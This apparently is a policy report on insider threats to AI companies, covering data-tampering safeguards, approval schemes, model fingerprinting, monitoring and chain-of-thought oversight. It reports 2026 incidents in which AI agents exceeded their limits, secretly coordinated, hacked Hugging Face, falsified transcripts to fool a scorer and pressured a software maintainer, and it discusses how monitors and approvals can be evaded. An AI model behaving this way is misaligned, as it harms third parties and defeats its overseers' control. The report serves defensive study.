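Training data is harder to review because there is so much of it. For a time, Anthropic checked a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards for conflicts with the document that sets out how Claude should behave. The company stopped running the check routinely because it found nothing that existing reviews had missed. A recent repeat also found nothing. These results are good evidence against widespread problems, but a sample could easily miss a few hundred planted documents.

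Companies also train models on text that other models wrote. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording which model produced each example, because a model can pass on a trait through examples that seem unrelated to it. This transfer occurs when the two models share a base model, as successive versions of a company's model often do. Investigators could use the record to identify later models that may have the trait, though the record would not stop the trait from spreading.

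### Requiring more than one person's approval

Banerjee and Aarne want at least two people to approve any change to a dataset or data filter, and any decision to deploy a new model. The protection this gives depends on how independent the approvers are.

Suppose each of two approvers has a 2% chance of being compromised, meaning that they would knowingly approve a harmful change. If the two are independent, the chance that both are compromised is 0.04%. But if they report to the same superior, whoever pressured the first can also pressure the second. If the second gives in half the time once the first has, the chance rises to 1%, 25 times as high.

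| Approvers | Chance that all are compromised |
|---|---|
| One | 2% |
| Two, independent | 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% |
| Two, same superior | 0.02 × 0.5 = 1% |
| Three, same superior | 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5% |
| Two with the same superior, plus one independent | 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.02% |

Adding one independent approver helps far more than adding another from the same team. If each extra approver under the same superior also had a 50% chance of giving in, it would take seven of them to do better than two independent ones. The independent approver could come from a security team that reports to the board, or from an outside body.

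It also matters who chooses the approver. If 50 people are eligible to approve a change and each has an independent 2% chance of being compromised, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them is (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). A dishonest engineer who can choose any of the 50 may well find an accomplice. If the system assigns the approver at random, the chance that the approver is compromised is only 2%.

These figures hold only if an honest approver always spots a harmful change. If honest approvers missed a well-disguised one 30% of the time, a dishonest engineer would get it past a randomly assigned approver about 31% of the time (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.3). A company in that position would gain more from giving approvers time to read carefully than from vetting them more strictly. An executive who can waive the rule can bypass even careful approvers.

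### Guardrail-free models

A model without guardrails would not refuse to help someone plan how to tamper with another model. Delaney and colleagues want companies to report how many people can use such models. A company can also log every use, which discourages misuse, but someone has to read the log to catch it.

The safest option would be not to train models without guardrails, but testers need them. As Delaney and colleagues note, Anthropic used a version of Mythos Preview without safeguards in a trial of how much it helped people with virology, and in tests of how well it could run influence operations. An ordinary version might have refused to take part, and the company would have learned less about what the model could do. A reasonable compromise is to keep such models on a separate system for testers and delete them after testing.

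Anyone who can fine-tune an ordinary model may be able to remove its guardrails, so even a complete ban on guardrail-free versions would not be enough. Fine-tuning access to the most capable models therefore needs limits as strict as those on guardrail-free versions.

### What a fingerprint can and cannot reveal

The hashes, or fingerprints, that show whether a model has been swapped also work for datasets and programs. A company can sign each hash with a secret cryptographic key so that anyone can check who vouched for the file.

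A fingerprint of a model's weights reveals only changes made after the company records it. Suppose an insider adds poisoned documents to a dataset in March. The company trains a model on the data from April to June and records the fingerprint of the finished weights on 1 July. If someone swaps the weights in August, the fingerprints will no longer match. But the March poisoning affected the weights before the company fingerprinted them, so the poisoned model will pass every later fingerprint check.

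Companies should therefore start recording fingerprints as early as possible:

| What the company fingerprints | What this reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Data on arrival | Documents that someone later adds, edits or deletes | Poison that was already in the data |
| Data after filtering | Edits between filtering and training | Poison that the filters let through |
| Training code after review | Edits that reviewers never saw | Harmful code that they approved |
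| Finished weights | A later swap or edit | Anything that went wrong in training |

The records need protection too, because an insider who can replace both a file and its fingerprint (hash) leaves no mismatch to find. Banerjee and Aarne suggest storing data on drives that nobody can overwrite, keeping copies in several places and logging every change. A company could also give an embedded evaluator a copy of each fingerprint. This would reveal no secrets, since nobody can reconstruct a model from its fingerprint.

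The biggest gap is during training, when the weights change at every step. Banerjee and Aarne discuss saving the weights, data and settings at each step, but they expect this to require too much storage. For a 10-terabyte model and 100,000 steps, the weights alone would take up a million terabytes. Hashes of those weights would take up only about 3 megabytes, but they are useful only if an auditor can repeat a step and get exactly the same result. Training runs today are not exactly repeatable, so they call for research on making them repeatable.

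### Checking that answers come from the approved model

A matching hash shows that the approved weights are in storage, but users might be talking to a different model. Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly checking the models in service against the approved hashes. Ideally the hardware would enforce this check, so that someone who controlled the software could not fake the result.

Anthropic has also tried to check its models' outputs. *Previous goals*, an archive of the company's safety plans, explains that very sophisticated attackers might one day modify its models after training, either to sabotage its work or to make the models serve the attackers' goals. By October 2026 Anthropic had built a prototype for "inference verification" (inference means running a trained model), which checks whether outputs from its live systems come from a specific set of weights. It had also begun to sign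 all of its internal token traffic, the text fragments that pass to and from its models, so that it can detect changes made in transit. The signing has caught one fault, which Anthropic describes as extremely rare and benign. This suggests that the system can detect small errors, though a red team's attempt to swap the model would be a better test.

One way to verify outputs is to re-run a sample of requests on a trusted copy of the weights and compare the answers. Suppose a company re-ran 1% of requests and could always tell when an answer came from the wrong model. If a substituted model had answered 300 requests, the company would have a 95% chance of detecting it (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If it had answered only five, the chance would be about 5%. This method would quickly reveal that someone had replaced a model for all users, but it might miss a replacement that served a single government official.

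Checking a model's weights against a fingerprint of the approved version does not detect a loyalty planted before the company approved the model, and neither does inference verification. Checking the weights also misses changes to the prompt, such as those made to Grok.

### RAND's five security levels

The best-known scale of security for AI companies comes from the American research organisation RAND. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues defined five levels according to the attackers that a company could probably stop:

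| Level | Attackers | Resources of a typical attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One specialist, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten specialists, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hackers in routine operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

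On RAND's scale, an employee acting alone belongs at level 3, but one working for a major intelligence service may have the resources of level 4 or 5. The scale is about theft, and Banerjee and Aarne point out that no equivalent exists for integrity, so a company could do well on it and still let one engineer edit its training data undetected.

In 2024 RAND judged that level 5 was not yet achievable, and that companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it. Among other things, it recommended starting to build completely isolated networks for training and research. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that such networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had run workloads in prototype high-security environments to measure the effect on productivity, and had begun using some of the necessary controls,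 but had done little on the corresponding physical security.

Anthropic plans to run inference in isolated environments in the near future. Inference is probably easier to isolate than research, because researchers constantly have to change the models and data. But isolating inference protects a model only after training, and an insider would usually introduce a secret loyalty before then.

### What companies say about insiders

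Anthropic has been open about the limits of its defences. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) introduced the ASL-3 security standard, which mainly concerns theft because it aims to prevent people from illicitly obtaining model weights. Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month, May 2025. The earlier version excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered, while the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised. Delaney and colleagues quote the company's February 2026 Risk Report, which said that stopping sophisticated insiders "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

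Anthropic aims to have made a strong majority of the improvements on an internal list by 1 July 2027. These improvements would protect its training as well as its weights. The company thinks AI could plausibly fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its safety goals by then, but some of the improvements could come after the models that make them most necessary. Anthropic gives all full-time employees an unredacted version of these plans so they can hold the company to its promises, but this also lets a disloyal employee read them.

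OpenAI and Google DeepMind have said less about which insiders they expect to stop, at least in the passages Delaney and colleagues cite. OpenAI's safety framework requires safeguards to withstand malicious people inside or outside the company, as well as misaligned models. Google DeepMind's framework gives examples of safeguards for important internal uses in which a model might undermine human control. Neither passage commits the company to a particular level of protection against its own staff.

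### The bugging case at OpenAI

In October 2026 US prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer and Saudi national, with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarises the Justice Department's account. On about 30 September OpenAI staff found an encrypted recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, and the company concluded it had been there for about two days. Prosecutors say cameras showed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to enter it, and that he had used a productivity tool to look up meeting rooms and calendars.

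OpenAI fired Alfozan, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug in the company's San Francisco* (2026). He is presumed innocent. In November a judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that his lawyer's motion said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not over. They then asked the court to revoke his release because of his ties to Saudi Arabia, including extensive communications with government officials, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

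He is charged with eavesdropping, not with altering a model, so fingerprints and code review would have made no difference. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*, report that researchers see the case as a reason for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. If the allegations are true, a rule about who could enter the room did not keep him out. A rule against editing datasets and weights can fail in the same way if the company doesn't also block the edits. The case also shows why physical security matters, since even an isolated network is vulnerable to someone who can walk up to the machines.

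### What the controls cost

Banerjee and Aarne say that many of these controls significantly reduce productivity, which discourages companies from adopting them. They don't estimate by how much, and Anthropic's October update gives no results from its productivity tests.

The work of reviewing changes could outgrow a company's engineering staff. As a rough illustration, suppose that 1,000 engineers each make five changes a day and that a second person spends 15 minutes checking each one. Checking would take 1,250 hours a day, or about 156 people working full time. If AI agents made ten times as many changes, it would take about 1,560 people. The company could have humans check only the changes that affect how a model learns. If those were one in 20, checking them would take about eight people, or 78 after the tenfold increase. But someone would have to decide which changes belonged in that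 group, and an insider plotting to alter the model would try to keep theirs out of it.

Research could reduce these burdens. Repeatable training runs would let auditors check a few steps without storing everything, and better tools could automatically record where data came from. Anthropic has considered studying the use of confidential computing throughout its research. This technique keeps data encrypted even while a chip processes it. The company has also considered having all its staff work with models through a programming interface instead of handling raw weights, which would let it enforce its rules in one place. It listed both as candidates for its long-term security projects but chose isolated environments and inference verification first.

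Banerjee and Aarne doubt that market incentives alone will lead to enough investment in this work. They want the US government to fund research programmes, publish voluntary security standards and have its intelligence agencies test companies' defences by attacking them. Such tests would also show which expensive controls are worth having.

### AI agents as insiders

The same controls have to apply to AI agents that do engineers' work. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that the US government should treat AI models in sensitive work as insider risks. Most official definitions of an insider refer to a person or personnel, so existing programmes may not cover AI. Delaney and colleagues note that Europe's Code of Practice, by contrast, explicitly requires signatories to protect against insider threats that include models sabotaging systems or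 copying themselves out.

Pistillo and colleagues call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that human insiders pose. They base this partly on experiments in which models sabotaged work, lied to their overseers or secretly gained access to restricted tools. They acknowledge that models may not behave this way in ordinary use. But companies cannot rely on tests to identify which models they can trust. After Claude models had hacked outside systems, Anthropic said that its audits before release had not led it to expect such severe misalignment. An agent should therefore have limited access even if it has passed every test.

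Some controls are easier to apply to AI agents than to people. A company can give an agent permission for a single task, withdraw it an hour later and record everything the agent does, without the privacy concerns that recording an employee would raise. It can also test the agent in a simulated version of its job to see whether it abuses its access. But the threat of prison or dismissal does not deter an agent as it might a person, and an agent may be better than any employee at finding flaws in the controls. Delaney and colleagues therefore want companies to report whether models can extend their own permissions, and how much of the code they write goes into use without human review.

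Approval rules need the most adjustment. If one copy of a model writes a change and another copy approves it, a secret loyalty in that model would affect both. In the earlier example, two independent approvers had a 0.04% chance of both being compromised. If both approvers are copies of a model that has a 2% chance of being compromised, that figure rises to 2%, the same as with one approver. A model from another developer would help as the second approver, unless that developer had trained it on the first model's outputs. For changes that could affect the next model's loyalties, at least one approver should be a human who does not answer to whoever requested the change.

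## Monitoring what AI systems do and what people ask of them

Restricting who can alter a model does not stop people and AI agents from misusing access they are supposed to have, so companies rely on monitoring to catch them. The monitoring that AI companies described in 2026 was mostly meant to catch agents that exceeded their instructions. Even so, several serious incidents involving such agents lasted days or weeks because no monitor was running in the right place or staff did not act on the warnings. A person using an obedient model to plan a power grab would have been harder to notice than any of those agents.

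### How a monitoring system works

A monitor can review only what the company has recorded. Four kinds of record are useful:

| Record | What it can reveal about an AI system acting on its own | What it can reveal about a person directing an obedient one |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | The instructions the system was meant to follow | What the person wanted, and how that changed over time |
| Actions, such as commands run and websites visited | Steps that nobody asked for | What the system did for the person |
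| Written reasoning | Why the system took a step | How much the system knew about the person's purpose |
| Computing use | Work that no employee started | A large project that appears in no plan, or a powerful model with one user |

A few checks run before an action takes effect. AI companies screen for dangerous requests, such as those for help with weapons, and refuse them immediately. Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, has an "auto-review" mode in which another model examines any action that needs extra permissions, then blocks it or asks the user to confirm it. Blocking makes sense when an action is hard to undo and seldom has an innocent purpose, such as copying model weights to an outside server. Blocking everything suspicious would stop a company's own security engineers from working.

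The company lets most activity go ahead and reviews it seconds or months later. Having a large model read everything would take a lot of computing power, so lighter checks usually come first. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything worrying to more powerful AI investigators, which examine the model's actions, written reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI estimated in August that this system took about 20% as much computing power as running the models.

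OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A model could therefore keep working for an hour after detection, which is a long time if hundreds of agents are sharing what they learn. OpenAI is building tools to end an evaluation if paged staff do not answer, and eventually wants severe alerts to shut systems down automatically.

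### Why a person is harder to catch than a rogue agent

When an AI system acts on its own, a monitor can compare what it did with what someone told it to do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which the company's staff tested a model that could work alone for very long periods. They told it to post some results only on the company's internal chat, but it also published them on a public website. OpenAI found that checking one action at a time was not enough, because each step could look acceptable while the full sequence produced a result nobody would have approved. It paused access to the model and built a monitor that follows the whole session.

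OpenAI tested the new monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. When the monitor detects a possible problem, it pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

That design works only if the user is honest. If the user is plotting a coup, the alert goes to the plotter, who can resume the session. A monitor meant to catch malicious users has to alert someone who does not answer to the person it flags. It also cannot rely on mismatches between instructions and actions, because an obedient model does what the plotter asks.

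The requests themselves don't have to look unusual either. An executive at an AI company might ask a model which senators are undecided about a defence contract, whether the control software of a military drone has security flaws, and what powers a president has in an emergency. Lobbyists, security researchers and lawyers ask such questions every day. The executive also has permission to use the model, so access controls would not flag the requests.

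The combination of these three subjects may be more revealing than any one of them. Suppose 5% of a company's 5,000 employees ask about each subject in a given month. That is 250 people per subject, far too many to investigate. If the interests were unrelated, fewer than one person a month on average would ask about all three (5,000 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.6). In practice they are related, and the team that sells software to the army might ask about all three every week. The monitor therefore has to connect sessions over months and know each person's job. A plotter can make this harder by giving parts of the work to assistants who do not know what it is for.

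Developers also lack examples of AI-enabled coups to learn from. OpenAI could replay real misbehaviour by its agents, but nobody has attempted a coup of this kind. A company could ask trusted employees to act out a plot over several months and see whether its monitor flagged them, though the result would depend on how well the employees imagined what a real plotter would do.

Some steps in a coup have almost no innocent explanation, and the clearest example is building a secret loyalty into a model. In the fictional story of Nathan Reeves, most of his requests could have passed for the work of a busy project head, but his order to make future systems loyal to him could not. A company can therefore expect more from monitoring its own AI development than from trying to infer political motives in ordinary conversations.

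### Few true alerts among many false ones

Harmful sessions are so rare that even an accurate monitor mostly raises false alarms. Suppose a company's models handle 10 million sessions a day, of which 10 are harmful. If a monitor catches 99% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, it will raise about 10,000 alerts a day, of which only about 10 will be real.

A further check can remove most of the false alerts. This one keeps 90% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones:

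| | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions | Share that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10 | 9,999,990 | 0.0001% |
| Flagged by the monitor | about 10 | about 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Still flagged after the further check | about 9 | about 100 | 8% |

If each alert took a person half an hour to investigate, the company would need more than 600 full-time reviewers without the further check and about seven with it. But the two stages together would miss about one harmful session a day, or about 400 a year.

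These figures assume that the further check makes different mistakes from the monitor. Another model trained on the same examples and reading the same transcript would probably flag the same innocent sessions. If it kept 30% of the false alerts instead of 1%, reviewers would have about 3,000 to read each day. A check that uses other evidence, such as network records or the user's job, is more likely to be independent.

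Anthropic has run a search of this kind. In four incidents during hacking tests, a misconfiguration gave Claude access to the open internet, although it had been told that it was in a simulation with no such access. Anthropic then scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe or worse. If Claude had wrongly flagged even 0.1% of the transcripts it reviewed, people would have had 9,200 false alarms to read.

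Finding all four incidents is encouraging, but four is a small sample. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). Anthropic also knew about these incidents beforehand, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the search would find a kind of misbehaviour nobody had thought of.

False alarms are easier to handle when a company monitors its own staff. Suppose one of 5,000 employees is plotting, and a monitor assesses everyone's activity once a month with a false-alarm rate of 1%, ten times the rate in the earlier example. It would wrongly flag about 50 people each month, which a small team could handle. However, nobody knows how likely such a monitor would be to flag the plotter.

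A monitor also gets more than one opportunity to detect a plot that spans several sessions. If a plot took 20 sessions and each had an independent 10% chance of raising an alert, the chance of at least one alert would be 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). But the sessions would not really be independent, because someone who can disguise one request as ordinary work can probably disguise the next.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI monitor

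Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) is the more ambitious public plan. It sets 1 January 2027 as the target date for moving toward an "eyes on everything" state. The company wants to keep central records of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. The plan is unusually relevant to secret loyalties because one of its stated reasons is to make sure that no insider, outside attacker or AI model has manipulated Anthropic's training.

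Much depends on which activities count as critical. Changes to training data surely would, but an executive's private conversations about politics with an AI adviser might not. The choice of reviewer also matters, and as with approving changes, Claude should not be the only model that checks whether someone has tampered with Claude.

The roadmap sets the same date for a system that can investigate attacks with little or no human involvement. It would look for patterns across many users and interactions, which is necessary to find a plot spread over several accounts. Anthropic says it has already seen sophisticated, coordinated attempts to use its systems for espionage. Initially, the system will cover some of the company's products and look only for cyberattacks, so it would be more likely to detect a plotter hacking an army's computers than one planning how to win the support of its generals.

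METR, an outside group, spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents and found new vulnerabilities, according to FoxxeLabs' *Cross-Industry AI Safety Coalition Warns of Shrinking Window for AI Reasoning Oversight*.

OpenAI started by monitoring its coding agents. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says that before July the company monitored the written reasoning in a significant majority of its staff's use of these agents, and in many of its frontier training runs. It focused on models that combined advanced abilities with access to tools and sensitive systems. But it did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools, and the unmonitored runs included the hacking evaluations that led to the Hugging Face incident.

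Since August, OpenAI has required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some outputs and penalising others. For Astra, which OpenAI thought might have critical hacking abilities, the rule covers all use with tools. This closes an important gap, because companies turn off some safeguards during hacking evaluations to find out what a model can do. An insider plotting a power grab would look for a setting where a powerful model refuses little and, without monitoring, nobody is watching.

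These systems mainly look for misbehaviour by models. OpenAI's list of warning signs includes deception, data theft, sabotage and attempts to get around safeguards. An employee who told a model to steal data might trigger the same alarm as a model that did so unprompted, but asking a model for advice on winning over the army probably wouldn't trigger an alarm.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this chain of thought can reveal an intention before anyone could infer it from the model's actions. OpenAI (2025) reported that monitoring chains of thought had exposed models cheating on coding tests, deceiving users and giving up on hard problems. The company thought such monitoring might be one of the few tools available for overseeing superhuman models.

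The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 showed how useful monitoring can be. Two METR researchers and Redwood Research's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' transcripts. They found that agents openly reasoned about cheating on their test and recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). At least 20% of the agents in the sample showed clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions. They seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, even though anyone with the full transcript could read it.

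OpenAI calculated that if its August monitoring system had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, the company had already used lessons from that incident to improve its monitoring, and the next incident may involve behaviour that the system was not designed to detect.

A model's written reasoning is useful for monitoring only while the model has no incentive to disguise it. When OpenAI penalised models in 2025 for thoughts about misbehaving, most of the misbehaviour continued and the models learned to hide their intent. If a company trains a model against its monitor's alerts, the alerts may therefore stop while the misbehaviour continues. OpenAI recommended against training models directly on their reasoning until researchers find a way to do it without teaching models to hide their intent.

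Companies have accidentally graded models' chain of thought (CoT) during training. Anthropic's error with Mythos Preview affected about 8% of the model's reinforcement learning episodes, and the company was uncertain how much this had changed the way the model reasoned. OpenAI made a similar mistake and shared a draft of its findings with Redwood Research. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* welcomes the openness but raises the concern that companies may not develop practices that reliably prevent such errors before they affect several frontier models.

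Models can also leave things out of their written reasoning without any such training. In one experiment that FoxxeLabs reports, researchers gave models hints and checked whether their reasoning acknowledged using them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. But a model can use a hint without writing anything down, while many agents would find it much harder to carry out a plan over several days without notes. The low percentages are therefore a better guide to small biases, such as favouring one politician in an answer, than to a long and complicated attack.

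More than 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta have jointly warned that the chance to monitor models' reasoning may not last. The cover stories that Axios's sources described suggest that it may already be disappearing. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki said in August that the company had designed its training to minimise the chance of models learning to hide their intentions (Fortune, 2026). Classifiers that read a model's internal activity offer some protection, because they do not depend on what the model writes.

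None of these methods reveals a purpose that the user has hidden from the model. If a plotter asks for a list of flaws in a drone's software and says it is for a safety review, an honest model's reasoning will be about a safety review. Reading the reasoning helps more when the plotter relies on the AI for strategy, because it is difficult to get good advice on a coup without telling the model about it.

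### What people noticed in 2026, and how late

The Hugging Face intrusion began with tests of hacking ability. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately and without free access to the internet. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The technical report that OpenAI published in August lists several earlier warnings:

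| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the alert in July |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the internal network | Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
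| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of a service that agents had overloaded | OpenAI took the service offline, fixed some weaknesses and resumed hacking evaluations on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the evaluations and linked them to Hugging Face on 20 July |

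The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, and OpenAI took nine days to realise that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. But detection was only part of the problem, since people at OpenAI knew about the message board in May and again in June. The company has since promised clearer rules on which warnings staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

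Reading 70,000 messages at 30 seconds each would take one person about 580 hours, or more than 14 working weeks. Only automated monitors could have kept up with the agents, but someone would still have had to decide whether the results justified interrupting an important test.

Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they examined. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not people, and by 13 July they had found no way to change old entries. A tamper-evident log would not solve this problem, because it also preserves entries that were false when written. Investigators therefore need a second record of the same actions, such as network traffic logged by a machine the agents cannot reach.

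Outsiders discovered much of what happened next. On 4 September, four researchers described how agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis to collaborate on a test of web research. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) summarises their account. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had kept quiet about one such wiki for weeks.

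Within hours of the first news report, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller was finding more affected sites. He had his own AI agent search the web for the odd names and phrases that the other agents kept using, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Five days later, Satter and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that six sets of investigators had found more than 10 further sites.

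On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used US government websites in unexpected ways. They had accessed public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission sites and data from the Census Bureau. OpenAI learned of this during a review of past activity, not from an alert at the time. It found no sign that the agents had used the commission's passwords, seen private information or changed anything. Reading public pages is hard to distinguish from ordinary research, so a monitor would need information about the agent's task.

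*OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) also describes more serious activity. The testing organisation Transluce found signs that agents, apparently from OpenAI, had made a crude, failed attempt to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. Transluce also gave OpenAI new details, found on the open web, of agents' activity on government sites. Outsiders could help in these cases because the agents had left traces in public, but they could not help in the same way with a plot that stayed on a company's own computers.

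The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took three days to notice a similar problem in July. It had run a hacking challenge 122 times on several models, with internet access and with the developers' filters against hacking turned off. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unapproved actions in total aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent offered malicious code to a real software project and invented people to pressure its maintainer. A human maintainer refused the code.

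AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) dates this behaviour to 25–28 July. On the morning of the 28th, general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour. AISI responded much better than OpenAI did to its own June alert. But the monitoring that raised AISI's alert was not designed to watch the evaluation, and it depended on the agent doing something conspicuous. AISI is now adding monitors that can flag or block an agent's actions as they happen.

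The day after AISI's alert, the testing company Irregular told OpenAI about another incident, in which a misconfigured test had given OpenAI's models access to the public internet. Developers therefore depend partly on other organisations to monitor models and tell them what they find.

Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reports that by late September OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, including escapes from test environments, hijacked websites and attempts to avoid monitors. Most were not known to have caused harm, and some came from tests meant to provoke bad behaviour. In one such test, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its environment in 1.5% of runs, but the task could not be completed without escaping. A company that ran 500,000 tests and found a problem in 2% would have 10,000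 incidents to examine.

A backlog like that could hide an agent that was quietly helping someone plant a secret loyalty, because its actions might look like another model taking a shortcut. Reviewing 30,000 incidents at half an hour each would take 15,000 hours, or more than eight years of work for one person. Reviewers could start with incidents that touched training data, model weights or the monitors themselves, since these are the most useful targets for both a plotter and a misaligned system.

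All these agents left obvious traces. They crashed a service, filled public websites with messages and argued with a stranger about code. Those that Wijk and colleagues studied were trying to score well on a test and showed no sign of hiding from human investigators. If monitoring often caught agents like these late, it would probably do worse against a secretly loyal model or a careful executive.

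### Privacy and data retention

Monitoring is intrusive, and false alarms make it more so. In the example with 10 million sessions a day, reviewers who relied on the monitor alone would read about 3.65 million innocent sessions a year. The further check would cut that to about 36,500. Some of these sessions would contain medical records, legal advice or the plans of an opposition party. A party organising a lawful campaign against the government might look much like a group planning to overthrow it.

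Anthropic offers many customers "zero data retention", a promise not to keep what they send to its models or the replies. Hospitals, law firms and companies with trade secrets have good reasons to want this, but Anthropic acknowledges that giving it to every customer would greatly hamper its efforts to detect misuse. Under such a contract, an AI company can still check requests as they arrive and block dangerous ones without storing them, but it cannot review months of sessions for patterns or search old records after learning of a new kind of attack.

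Someone planning a coup would prefer a contract under which the AI provider deletes all records of use. Armies and intelligence agencies are among the customers with the most reason to insist on secrecy, and their AI systems would be the most useful in a coup.

Keeping data for a short time helps only a little. If a plotter made two revealing requests a month for a year, a company that deleted its records after 30 days could compare at most about two of the 24 at any time. It could keep flagged sessions for longer, but the early steps of a plot are the least likely to be flagged.

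Anthropic finished an internal study of the problem in March 2026. In May it decided not to set a public goal with a deadline, but said it was working on a major project to improve data retention for certain future models and would explain its thinking publicly. As a possible compromise, the customer could keep the records and give an outside body a cryptographic fingerprint of them each day. The AI company would never see the contents, and an investigator with legal authority could later check that nobody had altered the records. This would work better for a hospital than for an army whose commander was the suspect, because the commander could refuse to hand the records over.

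Employees also lose privacy. Complete records of what staff ask AI systems would show who had asked about whistleblower law or how to contact a journalist, and an executive with access to those records could identify likely opponents before they spoke up. A company can reduce this danger by having automated systems do most of the reading, hiding names until an alert has passed a further check, and logging every search a person makes. Anthropic's "eyes on everything" plan will need protections like these, because more complete records would be more useful to someone planning a power grab.

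## Safeguards when the person to guard against is in charge

Nearly all the people who run an AI company's monitors, guard its training data and write its reports to regulators answer to the chief executive, who is also one of the people best placed to use the company's AI in a coup. A head of government has similar authority over many of the officials who receive those reports. A safeguard can still constrain these leaders if they cannot disable it without help from people they do not control, but few safeguards met that test in 2026.

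### The removal objection

Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the protections it recommends on the way to seizing power. Someone who thinks this makes the protections useless could argue as follows:

1. Company chiefs, heads of government and military leaders are the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup.
2. They have authority over the staff who operate the safeguards.
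3. Anyone prepared to overthrow a government would first use that authority to weaken the safeguards.
4. Nobody else could stop them or repair the damage in time.
5. The safeguards therefore fail against the people most likely to attempt a coup.

Forethought agrees that the people in charge are the most dangerous, and says that security must withstand even the most senior insiders. Leaders also clearly have authority over most of the controls, and even METR's inspectors work at Anthropic by invitation. But Forethought argues that not every plotter would try to remove the safeguards, and that others might be able to stop one who did.

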